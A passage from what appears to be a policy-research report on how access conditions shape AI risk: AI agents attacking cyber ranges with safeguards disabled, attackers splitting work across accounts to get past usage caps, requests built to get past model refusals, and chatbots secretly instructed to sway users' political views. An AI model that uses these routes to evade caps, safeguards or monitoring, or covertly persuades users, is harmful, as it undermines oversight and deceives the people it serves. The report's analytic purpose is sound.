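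By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The simulation had become so easy that it no longer distinguished the best models from each other.

### Token budgets and usage limits

In *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues, from AISI and the security company Irregular, tested several models on this range with different token budgets. They found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, as Anterola and colleagues report. The gain must be in the number of steps completed, not in the probability of success as Anterola and colleagues describe it, because no model had completed the range when Folkerts and colleagues published their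 paper. For an agent that averaged ten steps, a 59% gain means about six more.

The improvement is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps. In this example, a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, adds six steps, which is about 1.8 per doubling. Moderate usage limits therefore do little to hold back an attacker. If a provider halved the allowance from 100 million to 50 million tokens, the attacker would lose fewer than two steps out of 16. Removing all six would require a 90% cut, which would also restrict a defender who wanted to test a large network.

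AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A firm cap below that level would have prevented every completion AISI had seen at the time, though agents could still have completed part of the task. The threshold will probably fall, because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

Across 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI similarly found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. A token cap therefore roughly limits the length of task an agent can complete. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability, and with 50 million they could complete tasks of about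 14 hours. AISI acknowledges that these hours are approximate, because experts work at different speeds and it has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

More tokens don't help every model equally. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models they compared on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to lack the ability to go further. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. Usage limits would therefore have mattered most for the models in between, which could make use of extra tokens and still had many steps left.

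Price alone is a weak limit on how many tokens a run can use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when AISI and Irregular raised the budget on a set of narrower cyber tasks to 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and none reached $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose above 10 million tokens.

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the token budget for each run grows, because very short runs almost never succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A provider that capped usage well below the budget with the lowest cost per success would make each success more expensive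 for both attackers and defenders.

All of this assumes that the cap applies to a person, but providers usually apply it to an account, so someone with ten accounts has ten allowances. The long test runs already consist of shorter stretches joined by summaries, so a job doesn't have to run in one continuous session. An intruder also doesn't lose access to a network just because a token allowance runs out. Ten accounts with 10 million tokens each could therefore come closer to the 100-million-token result than to the 10-million-token one.

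How much closer is unknown. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of the budget, but only on tasks outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, the ten short runs did better only once the total budget passed a point somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. At 10 million, they solved 72% of the tasks, against 66% for the one long run. On a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse when the budget was split. Starting afresh in each account would therefore waste some of the allowance on long jobs. Passing work from one account to the next might waste much less, but these experiments didn't test that.

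How well a usage limit works therefore depends on how well the provider can recognise a returning customer. Identity and payment checks help, as does monitoring across conversations. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes improving how its safeguards use context across conversations. With open weights, no provider can set a cap, so the only limit is the attacker's computing budget.

### Tools and starting access

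In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the model can always run commands and programs and starts with access to the network. Because neither condition varies, the scores can't be used to work out how much each contributes.

Other work suggests that the software around a model, called its scaffold, makes a large difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which attackers could improve an agent's capability by over 40% without exceeding a fixed computing budget. A provider that counts tokens would miss such an improvement. Old test results also become a less reliable guide to risk, since somebody may build a better scaffold for the same model a month later.

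Internet access is harder to assess because an agent can raise its test score by looking up the answers. In their own tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve write-ups, which are published solutions to hacking exercises. A real target, such as a particular hospital, has no published solution, but the internet can still give an attacker staff names and reports of recent software flaws. A fair comparison would test the same agent with and without access to ordinary websites, and block any solutions in both cases. Source code would need a similar comparison, because defenders usually have the code of their own software and outside attackers often don't.

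The starting foothold can be worth more than a large increase in tokens. Anterola and colleagues give a formula for the step that The Last Ones skips. An attacker who may get in either by phishing or through a software flaw has this chance of gaining initial access:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*(phishing)) × (1 − *p*(flaw))

Suppose phishing works against a given company 20% of the time and a software flaw 10% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the agent then succeeds in 60% of the networks it enters, its overall success rate is about 17%. These invented numbers illustrate how a range that supplies the foothold can produce a success rate several times higher than an attacker would get from outside. Some criminals start inside because they buy stolen passwords or have help from an employee, and for them the 60% is more relevant.

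### AISI's hardest range in December 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the builders had planted for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the builders of Zero Energy followed many of the usual recommendations for protecting a company network and did not plant a way in.

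Two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Twelve runs are too few to establish a model's success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 74% would have about a one in forty chance of succeeding in all 12.

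OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although it had nearly completed The Last Ones, an easier range, a few months earlier. Judging it by that earlier result would have greatly overestimated what it could do against a well-built network. People could also have underestimated the next models, because nobody could tell from a near-top score on The Last Ones that those models would solve Zero Energy every time.

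GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of more than 60% in both time and cost. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If a model can make its own hacking tools, a provider gains less by withholding ready-made ones, at least while the model can still run code.

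Several test conditions favored the models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that AISI disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public deployment, where the same underlying capability is subject to refusals and monitoring. The test is closer to internal use, or to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Nobody was defending the network, either. A public user can't control how well a network is defended, because that depends on the victim. A large bank may have staff watching its network at all hours, while a small firm may not notice an intruder for weeks.

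A setup error also gave the agents more starting access than AISI had intended. A public user of the same models would first have to break into the network and then obtain whatever extra rights the error supplied. The error may have made little difference, or it may have removed the hardest part of the attack. AISI could find out by rerunning the same models with the intended access, which would also isolate the effect of the starting position.

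The models had no human help, which put them at a disadvantage. A skilled criminal could correct an agent that pursued a wrong approach, or take over the parts it struggled with. GPT-6.2 Astra didn't need such help here, but a weaker model might benefit from it a great deal.

A successful run costs $168, which a small criminal group or a small company's security team can afford, so the cost hardly restricts attackers more than defenders. If public hosted access is safer than the Zero Energy result suggests, the reason must be safeguards, the difficulty of getting in or the victim's defences.

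### Safeguards on and off

To measure the effect of safeguards directly, a researcher would run the same model on the same cyber range with the safeguards on and then off. The closest published comparison is Anthropic's June 2026 test of Fable 5 with blocking classifiers, but it measures the classifiers' effect only on users who openly ask for forbidden help.

OpenAI tested the opposite situation, using requests designed to get past its models' refusals. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This test compares two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards as well as Anthropic's does, but it shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to misuse through a public account. The figures cover only the models' own refusals, and OpenAI also uses monitoring and other controls.

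A refusal rate is difficult to convert into a rate of successful attacks, because attackers' success also depends on the task and on the provider's monitoring. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one. One answer is enough for an attacker who wants a single piece of advice, but a long intrusion needs the model's help at many steps, so a refusal halfway through could end it. Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the account and close it.

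Users of the same hosted model may face different safeguards. OpenAI makes its models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The same test could therefore produce different scores on a new account, an established business account and a flagged account, and a published average might not match any of them.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates, and that OpenAI had made a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. OpenAI's 91.5% figure covers only requests that the model should refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure means little unless we also know what share of harmless security requests the same safeguards block.

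The missing experiment would compare the range scores of an attacker trying to get past working safeguards and a defender using the same type of account for honest work. AISI's Zero Energy test covers neither case. It gives an upper estimate for public misuse of these models on that range, which helps a government prepare for the worst but doesn't measure how much protection hosted access provides.

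### Adding a defender

The AISI ranges had no active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking AI agent against the same networks both with and without an AI defender, which could tighten security settings, look for intruders and respond during the attack. In some runs the defender guarded one important machine, in others every machine had its own defender, and in others a single defender had full control over the whole network.

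On one test platform, the attacker captured every target on two networks, one of six machines and one of 30, when no one opposed it. It captured none against the best defensive arrangement. On a military-style network, it captured all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. A simulated business was harder to protect, but the defender still slowed the attack to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines from 11 to six.

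The choice of defending model mattered most in that business network. A smaller model, which a company could run on its own computers, noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6. It still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. On simpler networks it protected the targets as well as Opus did. Detection evidently helps only if the defender then responds correctly, and a test that counts alarms would have wrongly ranked the smaller model above Opus.

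These are the largest effects of any changed condition in this group of tests, but they may not carry over to most companies. The defenders had access to the machines they protected and could start work at once. A real company has to keep its services running while it secures them, and it may hesitate to let an AI agent change its passwords. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplies exercise networks, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study dates from April 2026, so its defenders never faced models as capable as the two that solved Zero Energy.

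*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open test networks, found in June that attacking agents varied widely between runs, lost track during long sequences and left warning signals when they met defences. A company monitoring its network could act on those signals. Results from Zero Energy suggest that newer models have largely overcome the first two weaknesses, at least on that network. It had no defenders, so the results don't show whether newer models leave fewer warning signals.

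### From a range to a real attack

Some tests are more realistic because they use live networks, which have old equipment, odd settings and ordinary users that a cyber range can only imitate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe ARTEMIS, a group of AI agents that looked for weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. But such a test leaves out other things a criminal has to do, such as hiding from the police, finding a buyer for stolen data or collecting a ransom.

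Criminals can also choose their targets, which a cyber range doesn't allow. Someone who fails against a well-defended bank can try a thousand smaller companies and needs only a few to be careless, so even a low success rate may be enough. If the $168 run worked against only one real company in a hundred, each successful intrusion would cost an average of $16,800 in model use. Anterola and colleagues estimate that one successful ransomware attack on a large company does $4 million of harm. The criminals would receive only part of that sum and would have other costs, but the price of the model would be unlikely to stop them.

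A range helps estimate the probability of success in their formula. It doesn't measure the number of attempts, which depends on how many people want to attack, can get a suitable model and think they won't be caught. It also doesn't measure how much damage an intrusion does before the victim recovers. Two access modes could therefore have identical range scores but lead to very different amounts of crime, because one gives many more people access to the model.

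## Persuasion experiments in paid conversations and in ordinary use

Most persuasion experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics, so the AI model starts with a listener, just as it starts with a foothold in a network in AISI's cyber ranges. These experiments measure how well a model persuades someone who is already in the conversation. In a long field experiment in 2026, people chose their own topics, and the effect was about a tenth as large.

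### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person receives a message and then decides whether to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this account to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and pointed out that almost all earlier research had skipped the first step. Skipping it makes an experiment much cheaper, because a researcher who wants 1,000 conversations can pay 1,000 people to have them. If only one person in a hundred answers an unpaid invitation, the researcher has to contact 100,000 people, and those who answer may be unusually interested in politics.

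Message exposure is whether a person encounters the persuasive message. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people exposed multiplied by the average effect on those people. If a chatbot reaches 1% of voters and shifts their opinions by an average of ten points, it shifts the average across all voters by about a tenth of a point.

An intent-to-treat effect is the difference between everyone researchers tried to persuade and everyone they left alone. The first group includes people who never encountered the message, so the effect reflects both of Zaller's steps.

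Researchers can compare changes in opinion across surveys that use different scales by measuring them in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a change of 0.14 points is 0.1 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone in the middle past about 14% of other people, while an effect of 0.034 moves them past about 1%.

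### What paid conversations show

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average set-up moved people 9.4 points on this scale towards the model's side, and the researchers estimated 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

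Restricting only the largest models would do little to contain this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times more computing for training adds 1.6 points. They also had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's hosted service on 56,283 conversations with known changes of opinion. Anyone copying the method would need similar data and a capable second model, although a large open-weight model might be good enough.

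In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who had practised against the AI still trailed by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. A provider could impose similar limits, but they would make the model far less useful for most other work, and even a slowed model can talk to thousands of people at once.

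Most of the effect in that contest had faded five to ten months after the conversations. The AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A change of opinion is also a poor predictor of what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Using many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The effect on signing was concentrated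 among people who already supported the cause.

All three papers include a similar warning. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether people would "voluntarily sustain cognitively demanding political discussions" with AI outside a survey. The petition researchers suggested that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

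For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform to test persuasion in everyday use. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app. Its default model was DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had four weeks to get used to the platform, 3,160 entered the experiment.

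The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have fixed views on it and because it fits naturally into talk about jobs, money and automation. They divided the participants at random into three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the view of UBI that the person already held. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted.
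- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open argument (632 people).** These participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Everyone could earn $4 a week by holding at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

After eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated a survey question about paying every adult about $1,500 a month as a ballot measure, covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation changed it by 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear evidence that the covert effect grew over time.

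The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. They made both changes for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI.

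### Why the covert effect was so small

Lack of exposure to the topic explains only part of the gap. The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages over everyone, including the 40% who never encountered the topic. If the hidden instruction had no effect on them, its effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues made a stricter version of this correction, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 gives their estimate of 0.068, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136. The top of that range is far below 0.36.

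If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation on the 51% of people they reached, the average effect would have been about 0.18. Failing to reach the other 49% therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap and leaves a factor of about five to other causes.

The covert arguments were much shorter, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing also matters, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument could be weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because people's own use of the platform determined who was in it. Some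 participants in the open conversation may also have given the answer the chatbot was obviously arguing for.

Repeating the covert arguments might not have made them more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions encountered 1.87 covert arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the first group's opinions shifted no more than the second's.

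Covert persuasion worked better when the researchers chose the topic. In an earlier test on the platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media was good for mental health. Those people's views moved 0.17 standard deviations toward that position, relative to people whose chatbot gave both sides. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference had fallen to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant.

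| Test by Velez and colleagues | Who chose the topic | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument, whole group | Participants | 0.034 |
| The same, adjusted for who met an argument | Participants | 0.068 |
| Covert argument about social media | Researchers | 0.17 |
| One open argument about UBI, registered voters | Researchers | 0.36 |
| One open argument about UBI, survey volunteers | Researchers | 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2, 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5 |

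The last row comes from a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Their views changed more than the registered voters' did, so the people who usually take part in persuasion research may be easier to persuade than most. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also compared chatbots from several companies. Claude models tended to be the most persuasive, but DeepSeek had about 70% of Claude's effect. A campaign that lost access to Claude could switch to an open-weight substitute such as DeepSeek and keep most of its persuasive effect on people willing to listen.

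### Limits of the field experiment

The experiment covered one issue, which the researchers chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. They expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. Payment probably made people chat more than they otherwise would, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more wary.

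A determined company could do more than the researchers did. Their chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 11% of the conversations that seemed to offer an opening. They changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. The researchers dropped a planned second survey because the effect in the first was so small, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

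The experiment measured opinions, not actions. The petition results suggest that AI may be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. A chatbot that quietly encouraged one party's supporters to vote might have more influence than one that argued about policy, but this experiment couldn't have detected its effect on voting.

### What it costs to find listeners

A campaign usually has to buy the audience that a company with a popular chatbot already has, and Chen and colleagues estimated the price. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that chatbots based on Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a video raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support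 rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, the figure the researchers used as the lasting effect.

They then bought an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The cost per persuaded voter follows in three steps:

1. The advertisement cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each.
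2. Running the AI model added about $0.05, for a total of $3.68 per conversation.
3. At 5 points, 100 conversations win five voters, so each voter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

The researchers repeated the calculation for a conventional YouTube video advertisement, an advertisement that offered a $1 reward, and recruitment through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
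|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement's effect would be a hundred times smaller in the real world than in the survey, because people pay less attention outside a survey. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain, and the median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, partly because field studies often find that campaigning barely changes votes. However, they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

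The comparison depends almost entirely on those two assumptions. If 14% of the advertisement's survey effect survives, which is the experts' median estimate, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. It stays cheaper than the $74 chatbot as long as more than about 1.4% of the effect survives. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI makes persuasion cheaper.

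The $53 figure also counts anyone who sent the chatbot a single message. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, only 73, or 0.9%, sent two or more. Counting only those 73 raises the cost to about $73 per voter. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

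A real campaign had a similar response rate. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired the company Convos to text voters. Deseret News (2026) reported that messages to more than a million voters led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or roughly 1%. The group aimed its assistant at undecided voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, and the assistant identified itself as virtual. If each conversation had the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, 10,000 conversations would win about 500 votes.

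### How people react to AI campaigners

Voters dislike AI outreach, but they seem no less willing to take part in it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine contact from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a human, others to an AI chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI version nearly 0.6 points less acceptable and the organisation behind it about half a point worse, but they were equally willing to take part in either. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI, so a chatbot might reach a few voters who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

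These were reactions to a description, and people may behave differently when they receive an actual message. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the discussion site Reddit replied less often to an obvious bot than to an apparent human, though the messages were about awards, not politics.

Knowing that the other party is an AI may matter little once a conversation has started. Chen and colleagues' chatbot presented itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. The timing of a label could therefore be important. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson said that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter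 replies. A rule that required a label only once the AI takes over would come too late to influence the voter's decision to reply.

Covert persuasion can also put users off. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also about 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send significantly fewer messages during the experiment, but they were being paid to chat.

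### What would raise message exposure

The clearest way to raise exposure is to control what users see first. After Velez and colleagues changed the home page and news digest, roughly 380 more people in the covert group encountered UBI within about three weeks, compared with about 32 new people a week in the two weeks before the change. A company whose chatbot is the default on a phone or in a search engine could make similar changes for many millions of people.

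A platform's owner can also have its chatbot raise a subject that nobody asked about. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This greatly increased exposure to the claims, but was so conspicuous that it made the news.

Companion apps, which people use for friendship or emotional support, might increase both exposure and acceptance, because users may talk to a companion every day and trust what it tells them. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people form attachments to them, but there is little direct evidence for this yet. In the field experiment, people who already trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to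 chance. The experiment also covered only four weeks with a general-purpose assistant, so it is weak evidence about long relationships with companions.

All of these methods require an audience as well as a model. Someone who downloads open weights or buys hosted access gets a model that can persuade people, but no audience. Covert influence operations without an established following have the same problem. The provider of a popular chatbot already has an audience, and it isn't subject to the vetting and usage limits that restrain its customers. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had equal access to a provider's models, the provider could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

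### Small effects on many people

Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election. Suppose a million of a state's five million voters use one chatbot as heavily as the participants did. If covert persuasion moved 1% of them from no to yes on a ballot measure, those 10,000 votes would change the margin by 20,000, or 0.4% of all votes. At $74 per persuaded voter, a campaign would pay $740,000 for the same result, while the chatbot's owner would pay almost nothing.

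The real number would probably be smaller than 10,000 votes. The estimated effect of 1 percentage point has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero, though it could also be several times larger. Participants were also given arguments against their existing view, so any of them could be converted. A company that supported UBI could gain votes only from people who didn't already support it, about 40% of participants. At the same conversion rate, it would gain about 4,000 votes, though opponents of UBI did change their views somewhat more than supporters.

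Chatbots also have few natural opportunities to persuade users about elections, because users rarely bring them up. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the experimental platform were about the 2026 midterm elections, even though the experiment ran in August and September of that year. Anthropic found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September were about elections and voting. A company could create more opportunities by having its chatbot bring up politics, but users would be more likely to notice.

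Outside auditors could also notice the hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and checking whether its answers become more political. This works well if the chatbot treats everyone alike, but if a company gave the instruction only for selected users, as the researchers did, an auditor's test accounts might not be among them.

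## Software developers given or denied access to AI

Programmers seek out AI because they expect it to help them work, whereas few voters look for a chatbot that will argue with them. Code-hosting websites record much of what programmers produce, so researchers can see how that work changes when programmers gain or lose access to AI. In 2023, losing ChatGPT reduced the average programmer's output little, if at all. By early 2026, Microsoft engineers who took up newer tools were completing about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have.

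### Three forms of coding access

The simplest form of AI access is autocomplete, in which a model suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, made by Microsoft-owned GitHub, brought autocomplete to the general public in June 2022. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can also explain an error or help plan a program, but in 2023 programmers still had to copy its code into their project and run it themselves. An agent is connected to tools that let it open and edit a project's files, run the program and correct its own mistakes. Programmers direct agents such as Claude Code and Copilot CLI by typing in a command window.

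Many studies count actions on GitHub, where programmers store projects in repositories. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request asks a project's owners to accept some changes, and the owners merge it if they agree. These actions are easy to count, but a programmer can save the same work as one commit or as ten. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that studies of AI and developer productivity used 187 different measures, and that a single study typically used five. Percentages from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

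### Trials that assign access at random

Peng and colleagues ran an early randomised trial in which programmers had to build a small web server. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, and less experienced programmers gained more. The task suited Copilot because it was short and self-contained, but it left out most of a programmer's ordinary work, such as understanding old code and reviewing other people's.

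Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, again with larger gains for less experienced developers. Weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft, about twice the increase of 7.5% to 8.7% at the consulting firm Accenture.

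*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they already knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight. The developers believed that AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time they save.

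METR's design compares developers with themselves, so differences in skill can't distort the result. But it needs people who will do half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 such people had become hard to find. METR (2026) ran a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

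METR believes the real gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the trial's rules. Some developers ran several agents at once, so the exact time spent on each task was unclear.

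The refusals show strong demand for AI, but they don't show how much faster it made anyone, since the developers in the first trial had been enthusiastic too. They are also relevant to whether a ban would work, because someone who turns down paid work to avoid coding without AI has an obvious motive to get around one.

### Comparing changes in two groups

When a government cuts off a whole country, researchers can't choose at random who loses access, so they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one.

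Suppose Italian programmers average ten commits a week before a ban and nine during it, while French programmers, who face no ban, go from ten to eleven. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the loss at one commit. But the French figures suggest that output would have risen by one anyway, so the estimated effect of the ban is larger:

(9 − 10) − (11 − 10) = −2 commits a week

This is correct only if Italian output would have changed as French output did without the ban. Researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the ban, but they can't check whether something else happened in Italy at the same time.

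### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Two research teams used GitHub records to study the ban's effect and reached different conclusions.

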